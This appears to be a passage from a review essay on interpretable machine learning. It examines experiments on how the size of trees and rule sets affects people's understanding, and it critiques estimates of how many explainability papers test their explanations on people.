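*Question depth* slowed people down most. Piltaver and colleagues define it as the depth of the deepest leaf that a person must reach to answer the question, so it depends on the question as well as the tree. If the first split in a tree of depth seven puts all the mammals in one leaf, classifying a cow has a question depth of one. For the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues compared questions of different depths, keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches at each split constant. Greater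 question depth significantly increased the time people took in 13 of 18 comparisons, and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18.

Extra leaves also slowed people down, but by less, and mainly when the question wasn't trivial. Someone classifying a single animal follows one path and can ignore the rest of the tree. The gap between the two effects was smaller when people had to check a general statement or find an unusual property, because they had to look at more of the tree.

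Piltaver and colleagues conclude that tree depth itself has no important influence on comprehensibility, but their direct evidence is a single comparison based on opinions. They left depth out of the timed analysis because they had very few pairs of trees that differed only in depth. Instead, they showed people two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth two and the other of depth four, and asked which was more comprehensible. About a third saw no difference, and only 29% saw more than a slight one. That 29% split roughly evenly between the two trees. The result is some reason to doubt maximum depth as a measure.

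People were also slower and less accurate when checking a negated statement than a positive one. This effect was larger than the effects of question depth, leaves or branches. None of the usual size measures counts negations, so two rules of the same length can differ considerably in how hard they are to read.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a model performs on one input and tested whether people took longer when there were more of them. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person used a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression model, which is a linear model whose total is converted into a probability. Nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject, because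 the data were artificial and the features were called *a*, *b* and so on.

For each model, participants first worked out the output for one input. They then said what the output would be after a small change to one feature, without a form for redoing the whole calculation. Slack and colleagues argue that a defence lawyer might need both skills, to check that a client's risk score is correct and to argue about how much a small change would alter it.

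Participants took longer as the number of operations increased. Slack and colleagues admit that this is perhaps unsurprising, since the materials led participants through the operations one by one. For trees, the operation count also depends only on path length. Each question adds three operations and the leaf adds two, so in their example a path of five questions takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32.

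The results of Slack et al. and Piltaver et al. therefore support much the same measure, the length of the path a person has to follow. They also give some support to average path length, which Wu et al. used in tree regularisation, as a measure of how long it takes to run a tree by hand on typical inputs. But they aren't evidence that people can describe how the whole tree behaves.

### Rules about aliens

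*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is the most careful comparison of different kinds of complexity. The researchers used decision sets, another name for rule sets, and wrote them by hand to control their structure. Participants read that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens. The rules in the recipe domain gave the foods that an alien would want in various settings, such as at the weekend or when laughing. Those in the clinical domain gave the classes of drugs that would treat an alien's symptoms. The rules had the same logical structure in both domains, but a mistake could be fatal in the clinical domain and only unpleasant in the recipe domain.

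Because the questions were about aliens, participants could not rely on prior knowledge, such as which drugs treat a sore throat in people. A dictionary on the screen showed, for example, which foods counted as grains and which drugs were antibiotics.

Participants did three tasks. In the simulation task, they saw facts about an alien and used the rules to choose a recommendation. In the verification task, they also saw a recommendation and had to say whether it agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they had to say whether the recommendation would change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, if one of the facts were different. Lage and colleagues recorded response time (for correct answers only), accuracy, and how difficult participants found the rules to use, on a scale from one to five.

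They varied three kinds of complexity in separate experiments:

- **Size.** The rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the conclusion of each rule had 2 or 5 terms.
- **New cognitive chunks.** A chunk here was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. There were 1, 3 or 5 of them. In the explicit version, each had a name and a line defining it, and the rules then used the name. In the implicit version, the rules spelled out the combination every time.
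- **Repeated terms.** The facts about the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

With two domains, this made six experiments. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took more than five minutes on one question, which left 367 of the 900. The results therefore describe people who could already handle logical rules fairly well, and may understate how much trouble complexity causes everyone else.

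The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds.

| Change to the rules | Clinical domain | Recipe domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.17 | +1.01 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +2.35 | +1.57 |
| One more new chunk | +6.04 | +5.88 |
| Chunks spelled out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.93 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | +1.90 | +0.88 |

Going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. After correction for the number of tests, the effects of chunks were significant in both domains, but the effect of repetition was not significant in either. Lage and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers have worked to reduce the overlap between rules, which amounts to penalising repetition. They suggest that more of that effort should go into limiting length and new concepts.

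The result for size is less certain, and the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, lines and terms had a significant effect only in the recipe domain, but according to the p-values in the table, they had one only in the clinical domain. The same contradiction appears in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the technical report on the experiments. Several other results are switched in the same way, so somebody probably mixed up the domains in either the text or the table. Either way, size had a significant effect on time in one of the two domains, and the estimates for the other point in the same direction.

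The design may also explain part of the gap between the effects of chunks and lines. In the chunk experiments, participants needed every chunk to reach the answer. In the size experiments, the facts about the alien appeared three times however many lines there were, so a longer rule set gave participants more text but no more mentions of those facts. Piltaver and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the parts of a tree that a question involves and the parts that a person can skip. An extra line that people had to work through might take them much more than one second.

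People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled everything out than when they used named chunks. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, because named chunks make the rules shorter. People may have been slower with named chunks because they had to look up each name's meaning on another line. Each name also appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. The psychological theory of chunks is mostly about units that people already know, such as the letters "FBI", whereas these readers had only just seen the definitions. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made rules faster to simulate.

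Naming a long combination reduces the total number of conditions, because the definition appears once instead of twice, yet the participants took longer. This is a problem for any measure that relies on that total.

### Accuracy

The evidence that complexity causes mistakes is weaker than the evidence that it slows readers down. The distinction matters because a patient reader can cope with a model that only takes longer to understand, but a reader who makes mistakes may come away with a false belief about what the model does.

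None of the kinds of complexity that Lage and colleagues varied had a significant effect on accuracy. They think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people spent more time on hard rules and still got them right. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower, because people guessed rather than run out of time. In Piltaver and colleagues' study, people classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time, which left hardly any room for size to make a difference. In their harder tasks, accuracy fell as question depth increased, but the drop was not statistically significant.

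Slack and colleagues found a clear decline in accuracy for decision trees when inputs needed more operations. Their trees had no limit on depth and used numerical thresholds on meaningless features, so participants had more chances to make mistakes than they would in a small tree about animals. For logistic regression and neural networks, they found no clear relationship between operations and accuracy. They state in their abstract, without qualification, that accuracy decreases as operations increase, which is a broader claim than their results support.

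Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in work first presented in 2017, varied the size of a model that predicted house prices and whether people could see its inner calculations. Lage and colleagues report that participants found it harder to accurately simulate models that were longer or whose workings they couldn't see. This is some evidence that size affects how accurately people can simulate this kind of model.

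Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured whether people noticed the model's mistakes. This needs a separate test because someone who simulates a model perfectly will also reproduce its mistakes. To notice that a prediction is wrong, a person has to compare it with something they know about houses. The experiments with aliens or features called *a* and *b* deliberately kept participants from using such knowledge. They can show whether people can follow a model, but not whether they would catch an error like the one about asthma and pneumonia.

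### Learning and memory at the checkpoint

Keller and colleagues tested the two checkpoint trees and a risk table under time pressure. The table gives a risk for each of the eight combinations of the three attributes, and the soldier's rule is to shoot if the risk is above 50%. The table gives the same answers as the trees, so the experiment compares only how well people can use each model.

The 186 participants came from the volunteer pool of a research institute in Berlin, with 62 for each model. Their average age was about 26, and 178 had no military experience. Each person studied one model for three minutes and then played a soldier guarding a checkpoint, watching clips of approaching vehicles from military training software. A vehicle arrived after about 27.5 seconds if it slowed down and 16.7 seconds if it didn't. After each decision, participants saw the outcome and then could view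 or skip feedback on whether they had applied the model correctly.

Training continued until a participant had classified each of the eight combinations correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. About 12 to 15 minutes later, after other tasks that included a numeracy test, participants took a surprise test in which they had to reproduce the model from memory.

| Outcome | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
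| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median trials needed to learn | 47.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median total time viewing feedback | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Mean error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Mean recall score | 98.0% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| Participants with perfect recall | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

People did better with the fast-and-frugal tree than with the complete tree or the risk table on every outcome. Keller and colleagues report effect sizes as *r*, for which 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Compared with the complete tree, the effects were 0.28 for the number of trials, 0.33 for viewing time, 0.20 for errors and 0.21 for recall. Compared with the risk table, they were 0.21 for the number of trials, 0.45 for viewing time, 0.26 for errors and 0.48 for recall. Keller and colleagues call all the effects large in the abstract, but label them from small to medium-large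 in the paper's tables.

The result for the number of trials is the weakest. Users of the other two models started to catch up after about 55 trials. In one analysis of trials 40 to 60, the overall difference between the models narrowly missed statistical significance, and it became clear only when Keller and colleagues looked at just trials 40 to 55. The comparisons of viewing time are more convincing. The smaller tree saved an average of 65 seconds per person against the complete tree and 101 against the table. For 5,000 soldiers, that comes to about 90 and 140 hours, less than the several hundred hours that Keller and colleagues estimate the smaller tree could save in training that many.

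The two trees in this experiment have the same depth and number of features, so neither measure can explain the difference in performance. The fast-and-frugal tree is smaller by every other measure in the earlier comparison, so any of those could explain the result. Testing them separately would require trees that differ in, for example, number of leaves but not average path length.

Different measures may matter for different outcomes, because a short path helps someone apply the tree to one vehicle, but memorising the tree means remembering every leaf. That would fit Piltaver and colleagues' finding that the number of leaves matters more when a task involves more of the tree, but Keller and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

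Keller and colleagues count eight parameters in both the risk table and the complete tree, and people learned them and avoided errors with them about equally well. But people remembered the table significantly worse (*r* = 0.29). Their parameter count can't explain this difference in memory, so the format probably matters. The table's users also had to remember how the risks related to the 50% threshold, while the tree showed the verdicts directly.

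People's memory scores also varied with their numeracy test scores when they used the complete tree or the table, but not when they used the fast-and-frugal tree. Nearly everyone had a perfect memory score with the fast-and-frugal tree, so numeracy could make little difference there.

Some participants reported using a single, even simpler rule that gives the same answers as all three models: shoot if there is one occupant and at least one other sign of hostility, and otherwise let the vehicle pass. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table did this, but only one user of the fast-and-frugal tree. Keller and colleagues treat this as an anecdote worth following up. If it holds, some people given a large model will simplify it in their heads, and the model's size will overstate the work they do.

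The participants were young civilians in a laboratory, and they saw the eight combinations in far more equal proportions than a soldier would. The advantage of the fast-and-frugal tree could be larger or smaller with real traffic.

### What people prefer

Piltaver and colleagues also showed participants pairs of trees and asked which was more comprehensible, on a scale from −3 to 3. Over 90% preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten, and the average rating was 1.92 in favour of the smaller tree. The average preference for a coloured diagram over a plain-text version of the same tree was 2.31, and the preference for meaningful names over meaningless ones was 1.54. So participants cared more about how the tree was drawn than about six additional leaves, and they cared nearly as much about its labels as about those leaves.

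When participants rated the difficulty of 11 trees one at a time, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. Piltaver and colleagues also proposed two measures that account for how far the leaves are from the top. The unweighted versions had correlations of 0.74 and 0.90, and the better of the versions weighted by the number of cases in each leaf reached 0.94, so neither measure beat a simple count of leaves. With only 11 trees, the exact values don't mean much, but the gap between leaves and depth is wide enough to make the number of leaves the better guide to how difficult people will say a tree is.

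Other studies have found that smaller models aren't always better, though several are hard to interpret. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 50 students compared pairs of models built by three tree algorithms and three rule algorithms, and judged trees more understandable than rules. Later papers disagree about what the study found on size. Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it as finding that understandability fell as complexity rose. Both could be true of different pairs of models, but then the study only weakly supports a general claim in either direction.

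Lage and colleagues also cite a 1994 paper by Elomaa on trees with a single question. Piltaver and colleagues cite it for the warning that a model can be so simple that it is neither accurate nor comprehensible. A 2013 qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues poses a more serious challenge. They varied the explanations of a recommender system and found that complete explanations were important for forming an accurate idea of how the system worked. This finding concerns what people understand, not only what they prefer, and complete explanations are usually longer.

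The conjunction fallacy is one psychological reason why people might prefer a longer rule without understanding it any better. In the standard example, people read a description of a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The combination can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the added detail fits the description and makes the story more convincing. A condition added to a rule could have the same effect on a reader who thinks it sounds relevant. However, the technical report by Lage and colleagues cites 2007 work by Lombrozo showing that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable.

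Such preferences are easy to collect, but they may be weak evidence of understanding. In two of the experiments they tracked performance. Piltaver and colleagues found that people rated questions as harder when they took longer to answer them, and Lage and colleagues found much the same with rules. But participants in both studies gave these ratings just after using the model, so they were reporting on effort they had just made. Lage and colleagues add that their participants may have liked fast tasks because finishing quickly meant a higher rate of pay. In their data the ratings followed time rather than accuracy, so someone who quickly reaches the wrong answer may still report that the rules were easy.

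Plausibility is a worse guide. Suppose a model contains the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule is short and clear, and a doctor finds it implausible because she understands it. Her objection could stop the hospital from using a dangerous model. If researchers scored rules by how plausible doctors found them, this rule would score badly, and an algorithm trained on the scores would learn to leave such rules out or add conditions that made them sound better. The model could then have the same flaw, but it would be harder to notice.

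Knowing doctors' preferences is useful to a developer, because a hospital can't benefit from a tree that its doctors refuse to use. But a doctor's preference for a longer or shorter tree doesn't show whether the doctor could predict the tree's output for the next patient.

### Other kinds of model and other tasks

All of this evidence about size comes from comparing models of the same class, such as one tree with another. Comparing different classes is harder because the models differ in much more than size. Slack and colleagues had the same people use three kinds of model, and the table shows the percentage who answered correctly. Guessing would give 50% on each task and 25% on both together.

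| Model | Working out the output | After a small change | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did best with trees, as most researchers would have predicted, but it isn't clear that size was the reason. Using a tree involves a series of comparisons, while the other two models require multiplying decimals. Logistic regression also requires an exponential, which participants were told to compute with a search engine. Slack and colleagues also note that the ranges of operation counts for the logistic regression models and the networks didn't overlap, so the effect of the count is hard to separate from the effect of model type.

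They suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but only their neural networks were that large. For a decision tree, 100 operations would mean a path of more than 30 questions, and it would be unsafe to conclude that people can handle any shorter path.

Researchers have also compared tables, trees and rules, and the best format varies from study to study. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had business students with no experience of these formats classify cases, check statements against a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. Piltaver and colleagues report that the students did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. In a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues, people using the models in games preferred trees to tables. Keller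 and colleagues found no clear difference between a table and a complete tree, except in recall, where the tree did better.

These results need not conflict. Keller and colleagues describe the theory of cognitive fit, according to which people work best with a format that suits the task. A table is good for looking up a single case, while a tree is good for seeing how cases relate, such as whether all vehicles that fail to slow down count as hostile. If this theory is right, there is no general ranking of formats, so comparing the number of leaves in a tree with the number of entries in a table can't show which format is easier to use in general.

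The task can matter more than the size of the model, and a leaf count reflects neither the task nor the reader. In the size experiments by Lage and colleagues, a counterfactual question took 14 to 21 seconds longer than a simulation question, which is more than the estimated time added by eight extra lines. The odds of a correct answer were also about a quarter as high as for simulation questions in the clinical domain and a fifth as high in the recipe domain. In the study by Piltaver and colleagues, participants were right 97.6% of the time when they classified an animal, but 72.8% of the time when they looked for an unusual property. In that harder task, experts got 89% right and students 64%, using the same trees.

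Lage and colleagues found that the different kinds of complexity had similar relative effects in all three of their tasks. That is encouraging for anyone choosing what to penalise in a rule set, but all three tasks involve simulating the rules, and performance on them may not predict real decisions.

Within one class of model, there is decent evidence that people work faster with a smaller model if it leaves out parts they would otherwise have to work through. For trees, this supports path length as a measure when the task is to follow one case. The number of leaves seems better when people have to consider the whole tree, though much of the evidence for that consists of opinions. Maximum depth has the least support of the three. Piltaver and colleagues found that it was only weakly related to people's ratings, and Keller and colleagues' participants had different success with two trees of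 the same depth.

The models were also small. Piltaver and colleagues' largest tree had 11 leaves, fewer than a full tree of depth four. Slack and colleagues' participants followed longer paths, but only for one input at a time. None of these experiments identified a depth at which people stop understanding a tree, so the depth limits of four and six in recent papers remain conventions.

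## How many papers test their explanations on people

Experiments like those of Piltaver, Lage, Keller and their colleagues are rare in a very large literature. Several reviewers have tried to count how often researchers test their explanations on people, and their answers range from under 1% of papers to about a third, mainly because they divided by different totals. Writers also cite a text by Doshi-Velez and Kim and one by the philosopher Andrés Páez on this question, but neither contains such a count, and both make narrower claims.

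### Doshi-Velez and Kim on common practice

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that researchers typically evaluated interpretability in one of two ways. Some found that a system was useful in a real or simplified application and concluded that it must be somehow interpretable. Others used a quantifiable proxy. They claimed that a class of models, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, was interpretable, and then presented an algorithm for finding better models within that class. Most of the recent papers on optimal trees follow the second pattern.

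Doshi-Velez and Kim argue in "Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" that tests in applications and proxy measures both rely to a large extent on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They answer "yes and no" to the question of whether this lack of rigour should worry anyone. They think the usual notions of interpretability are reasonable because those notions seem right to human beings, who are the correct judges. But these notions can't settle whether all the models in an "interpretable" class are equally interpretable, or whether every application needs the same kind of interpretability.

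"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) cites five papers as examples of evaluating interpretability in an application and four as examples of using a proxy measure. Each group includes some of Doshi-Velez and Kim's own work. The paper doesn't estimate how common either approach was. Its only figure for the field is a footnote's count of more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years, found through Google Scholar.

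Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper is therefore good evidence that proxies were one of two usual practices in 2017, but not that most papers relied on them or that tree depth was the usual choice. Depth appears only in their imagined table of tasks and methods. The example of depth as a proxy comes from Molnar's textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability*, in its account of their three levels. Someone who learned the scheme from the textbook could easily attribute the example to them.

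### Páez and the survey by Guidotti

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, first published in a philosophy journal in 2019, makes two remarks about the lack of experiments. The first is that there are "very few empirical studies about which kinds of interpretative models are easier to understand". His "interpretative models" are surrogates, so he is referring to comparisons between kinds of surrogate. The remark could be true even if every author tested their own method on people, because those tests might never compare, say, a tree with a linear model.

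Páez discusses one study in the text, a comparison of tables, trees and rules by Huysmans and colleagues. He considers it of limited use because the models were extremely simple and the only participants were 51 business students. A footnote adds a few more, including experiments by Piltaver and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues, and a 2018 study in which Fürnkranz and colleagues used 390 participants to question whether people accept rules because they are simple. "Very few" fits such a short list, but it is Páez's impression of the literature, and he didn't do a systematic search.

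Second, he argues that the right surrogate depends partly on how much time its users have, and that the literature has entirely neglected this. As evidence, he says that "not a single method" in a survey by Guidotti and colleagues comes with real experiments on how long it takes to understand a surrogate.

The survey is *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues. In the preprint, they wrote that "no one provides real experiments about the time required to understand an explanation". In the journal version, published in August 2018, they changed "no one" to "only few of them" and cited two papers, one by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) on decision sets and one by Wang (2017) on rule sets. Páez's wording is so close to the preprint that he probably relied on it, but the published version contradicts his claim.

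Even the preprint's sentence is only about time. Researchers can test whether people predict a model's output correctly without timing them, so a survey of papers that never measured time could still include many experiments on people. Elsewhere, researchers had measured time. Páez himself notes that Huysmans and colleagues measured response time, and so did Piltaver and colleagues and Lage and colleagues. Páez may have meant the time users can spare rather than the time they take, but Guidotti and colleagues were writing about the time an explanation requires.

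In a passage of the survey that Páez doesn't mention, Guidotti and colleagues observe that some of the works they reviewed approximate the complexity of an explanation by the size of the model, such as tree depth or the number of rules. They cite four examples. In their conclusion, they add that no work seriously addresses how to quantify how comprehensible an explanation is to humans. Both statements support the worry about size measures, but Guidotti and colleagues don't report how many of the works use them.

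### Reviews that examined every paper

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made a small count in *Explainable AI*, using the 23 papers on the reading list for a workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked people to suggest related papers, so Miller and colleagues had no influence on the selection. They left out one survey of psychological research and judged 17 of the other 22 papers to be on topic. A paper passed their validation test if its evaluation used data from studies of human behaviour.

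Of the 17 on-topic papers, four had human data, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with no method to evaluate. The four make up 24% of the on-topic papers, or 29% of the 14 that had something to test. Miller and colleagues call their survey a light scan and say it isn't even close to comprehensive. Even if the 17 papers had been a random sample, finding four would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 50%.

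Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) make this result sound worse than it was when they write, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, that none of the 23 papers included any empirical testing. Miller and colleagues gave four on-topic papers a pass, and they praise one paper on their list, in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, for its series of experiments on people. Guidotti and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of measuring a tree's complexity by its depth, so researchers who use a size measure sometimes test on people too.

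Suh and colleagues also summarise two other reviews. Wells and Bednarz (2021) looked at 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and found no user testing in 17 of them, leaving eight (32%). Nauta and colleagues (2023) examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence for its method, and one in five evaluated it with users. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) also gives a figure of about 20%, but takes it from another review, apparently Nauta and colleagues', so it isn't independent confirmation.

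The newest count, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, covers papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers mainly about explainability and to answer 20 yes/no questions about each of the 617 that remained. According to the model's answers, 77% of these papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study.

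To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 88% of them. This is a weak check on the user-study count because, with 20 different questions, a sample of 25 would on average include only one or two about user studies. Even small error rates matter when the share is this low. If the model wrongly reported a user study in just 5% of the papers that had none, more than four in ten of its reported user studies would be false. It could also have missed real studies, so the true share could be higher or lower than 11%.

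The 617 papers also include many that readers would not expect to test on users. About 19% are on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they are primarily criticizing methods that claim to help people who work with a system or are affected by it, not research that mainly seeks a scientific understanding of neural networks, but their 11% figure covers both kinds of paper.

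They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project involving explanations. Only four (11.8%) had evaluated the explanations with a user study, while 15 (44.1%) had compared them with expert knowledge. The same number said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. The group is small, but its answers suggest that the habits in published papers extend to everyday work.

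### Reviews that collected only user studies

Some reviewers collect only papers that contain user studies. They can't say what share of all papers test on people, but their totals are a useful check on the other counts.

Rong and colleagues found 97 papers that tested explanations on people, drawn from five years of nine conferences on machine learning or human-computer interaction. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 from January 2012 to July 2022. The yearly number in that list rose from one in 2017 to 19 in 2019 and 84 in 2021. This doesn't show that a larger share of papers included tests, since the number of papers without them was growing too.

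*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications with user studies of one type of explanation, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input, usually an image, that most influenced a prediction. The user study was the main contribution in 48% of them and an addition to a technical paper in the rest. A review limited to papers proposing new methods could therefore miss about half of these studies, including any that test someone else's method.

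In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. This is the largest collection, with almost five times as many papers as Suh and colleagues found in the same year.

### The 0.7% figure

Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian for three months and published their exact search terms, which makes their count easy to examine. They proceeded in four steps:

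1. They searched Scopus, a database of research publications, for papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They left out reviews, workshop papers and papers in other languages than English. This gave 18,254 papers.
2. They kept only the papers whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253.
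3. They read these papers and removed 16 as off topic, which left 237.
4. Three people scored each paper on whether its authors had tested the explanations on people. In 128 papers they had, and in 109 they hadn't.

Suh and colleagues then divided 128 by 18,254 and got 0.7%. But they read only 253 of the papers, and counted the other 18,001 as having no human study because their titles and abstracts didn't contain one of the chosen phrases. The data therefore support only the claim that at least 0.7% of the papers tested on people. To conclude that fewer than 1% did, as the title says, they would need evidence that the unread papers contained hardly any human studies.

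The unread papers probably contain many experiments on people. Researchers may describe such an experiment late in a technical paper and leave it out of the abstract. Even if they mention it there, the filter accepts only certain phrases. These don't include "user study", perhaps the most obvious name for one, or "participants", although Rong and colleagues searched for both. The filter also depends on word order, so it would exclude an abstract with the wording "we evaluated the explanations with 40 doctors".

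The abstract by Pičulin and colleagues mentions user studies six times but contains none of the phrases that the filter accepts. Suh and colleagues would have had no reason to count this paper, because it is a position paper, but they would also have missed any technical paper that described its experiment in the same words. If all 607 papers in Pičulin and colleagues' collection were among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%. The two teams searched separately, so this figure only roughly indicates the size of the error.

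Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may be inaccurate, but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. This is a good answer to anyone who believes that most papers test on people. However, they chose the factor of ten as an illustration rather than estimating it from data. The error would be about sixteenfold if the true share were 11%, as Moshkovitz and colleagues found at three conferences, and nearly thirtyfold if it were 20%, as in the review by Nauta and colleagues.

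Someone could check this with little work by reading a random sample of 300 of the 18,001 papers. If none of them had a human study, the share among the unread papers would probably be below 1%, and the claim in the title would be well supported. If 30 of them did, the share would be around 10%.

The total of 18,254 will include some papers on law and policy that propose no explanation method, because the search also matches "transparent" near "AI". Suh and colleagues note that 16 of their 253 papers were off topic, and that removing the same fraction from the full set would leave the share at about 0.7%. But papers whose abstracts mention a user evaluation are more likely than most to have something to evaluate, so the off-topic fraction could be much higher among the rest.

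Suh and colleagues counted any paper with a human experiment that tested its method, however weak the experiment, which makes the share look too high. Of the 128 papers they counted, thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many just asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

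It's hard to say how many of the 109 papers that failed made claims they should have tested. Suh and colleagues label all the papers that passed the filter as having "claims about humans". But "human feedback", one of the accepted phrases, also names a common source of training data for AI systems, so a paper could pass without claiming that anyone understands its explanations. Other authors did make such claims. Some wrote that their method was explainable by design and therefore needed no experiment. Others implied that an explanation was obviously clear because it was concise or used natural language. Authors who report a small tree also argue from conciseness, but they attach a number to it.

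### Why the shares differ

| Review | Sample | Papers examined for a test on people | Share with a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on reinforcement learning | All | 32% |
| Miller and colleagues | 17 papers from a workshop reading list | All | 24% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 papers from leading AI conferences | All | About 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine learning conferences | All, by a language model | 11% |
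| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | 253 | 0.7% |

Most of the gap between the last row and the others comes from the number of papers used as the denominator. Suh and colleagues would have reported 54% instead of 0.7% if, like the other reviewers, they had calculated the share among the on-topic papers they read. That figure would be just as misleading about the field, because they had selected those papers for phrases that suggest a test.

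The other shares differ for more ordinary reasons. Those from the two smallest samples could be well off by chance. The reviews also covered different conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they note that user studies are more common. Their share of 11% is lower than the 20% Nauta and colleagues found, although the papers they reviewed are mostly newer. Researchers may have become less inclined to test on people, but the growth of mechanistic interpretability or mistakes by the language model could also explain the difference.

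The best guess is that between one in ten and one in five explainability papers at the large AI conferences include some kind of test on people. Nobody has a good estimate for the literature as a whole, but the share is very likely well above 0.7%, and nothing in these reviews suggests that it is above half.

None of the reviewers counted how often authors rely on a size measure. A paper without a user study may report tree depth, but it may instead evaluate faithfulness or show a few examples. These samples may also miss many papers on decision trees. Piltaver and colleagues, for example, call trees "comprehensible" in their title, a word that neither Suh and colleagues nor Moshkovitz and colleagues searched for. To find out how common the practice is, someone would have to collect papers that present depth or leaf count as evidence of interpretability and check whether each one tests the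 measure on people or cites a relevant test by others.

### Papers that claim only a better algorithm

Some papers don't need human studies, so a low share of papers with them isn't necessarily a bad sign. If a paper presented a way to compute the same optimal tree in half the time, people would see the same tree as before, and there would be nothing to test on them. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim exempts such papers. Miller and colleagues also say they don't want a human experiment in every paper, and they accept proxy studies as valid, especially early in a method's development.

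One good experiment can support many later papers that use the same measure for the same purpose. If a tenth of papers carefully tested the measures that all the others used, that would be enough. Suh and colleagues compare untested explanations to a drug sold without clinical trials. The comparison fits a new kind of explanation, but a new way of producing a kind that has already been tested is more like a cheaper way to make an approved drug, which doesn't require proving again that the drug works.

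This defence works only if someone has already run the right experiment, which is closer to being true for path length than for maximum depth. An author who shortens the paths of ordinary trees therefore has a reasonable excuse for not recruiting participants, but there is almost no excuse for an author who changes the form of the questions.

The defence also supports only the claim that an algorithm does better on a stated measure. Nemecek, Wu and their colleagues all claimed more than that. Authors who don't want to run an experiment can instead write "fewer leaves at the same accuracy", which is precise and still worth publishing.

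Another excuse for not testing on people is that experts in the field helped design the model. Suh and colleagues found this in a few of the papers without a human evaluation. Expert help is valuable because a doctor, for example, will probably choose features that mean something to other doctors. But Suh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Siu and colleagues as evidence that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand explanations they helped create. If so, their involvement is a poor substitute for testing the explanations on other users.

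Researchers also object that human participants are biased and that a representative group is hard to recruit. Suh and colleagues reply that the standard datasets for measuring accuracy contain human biases too, and that researchers use them anyway. This answers the complaint about bias better than the one about cost. Thousands of researchers can reuse an existing dataset for almost nothing, but every new experiment on people needs new participants. That is a reason to fund large experiments on measures that many papers share, such as path length and leaf count, before asking every author for a small study.

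## Páez's argument that understanding should be the target

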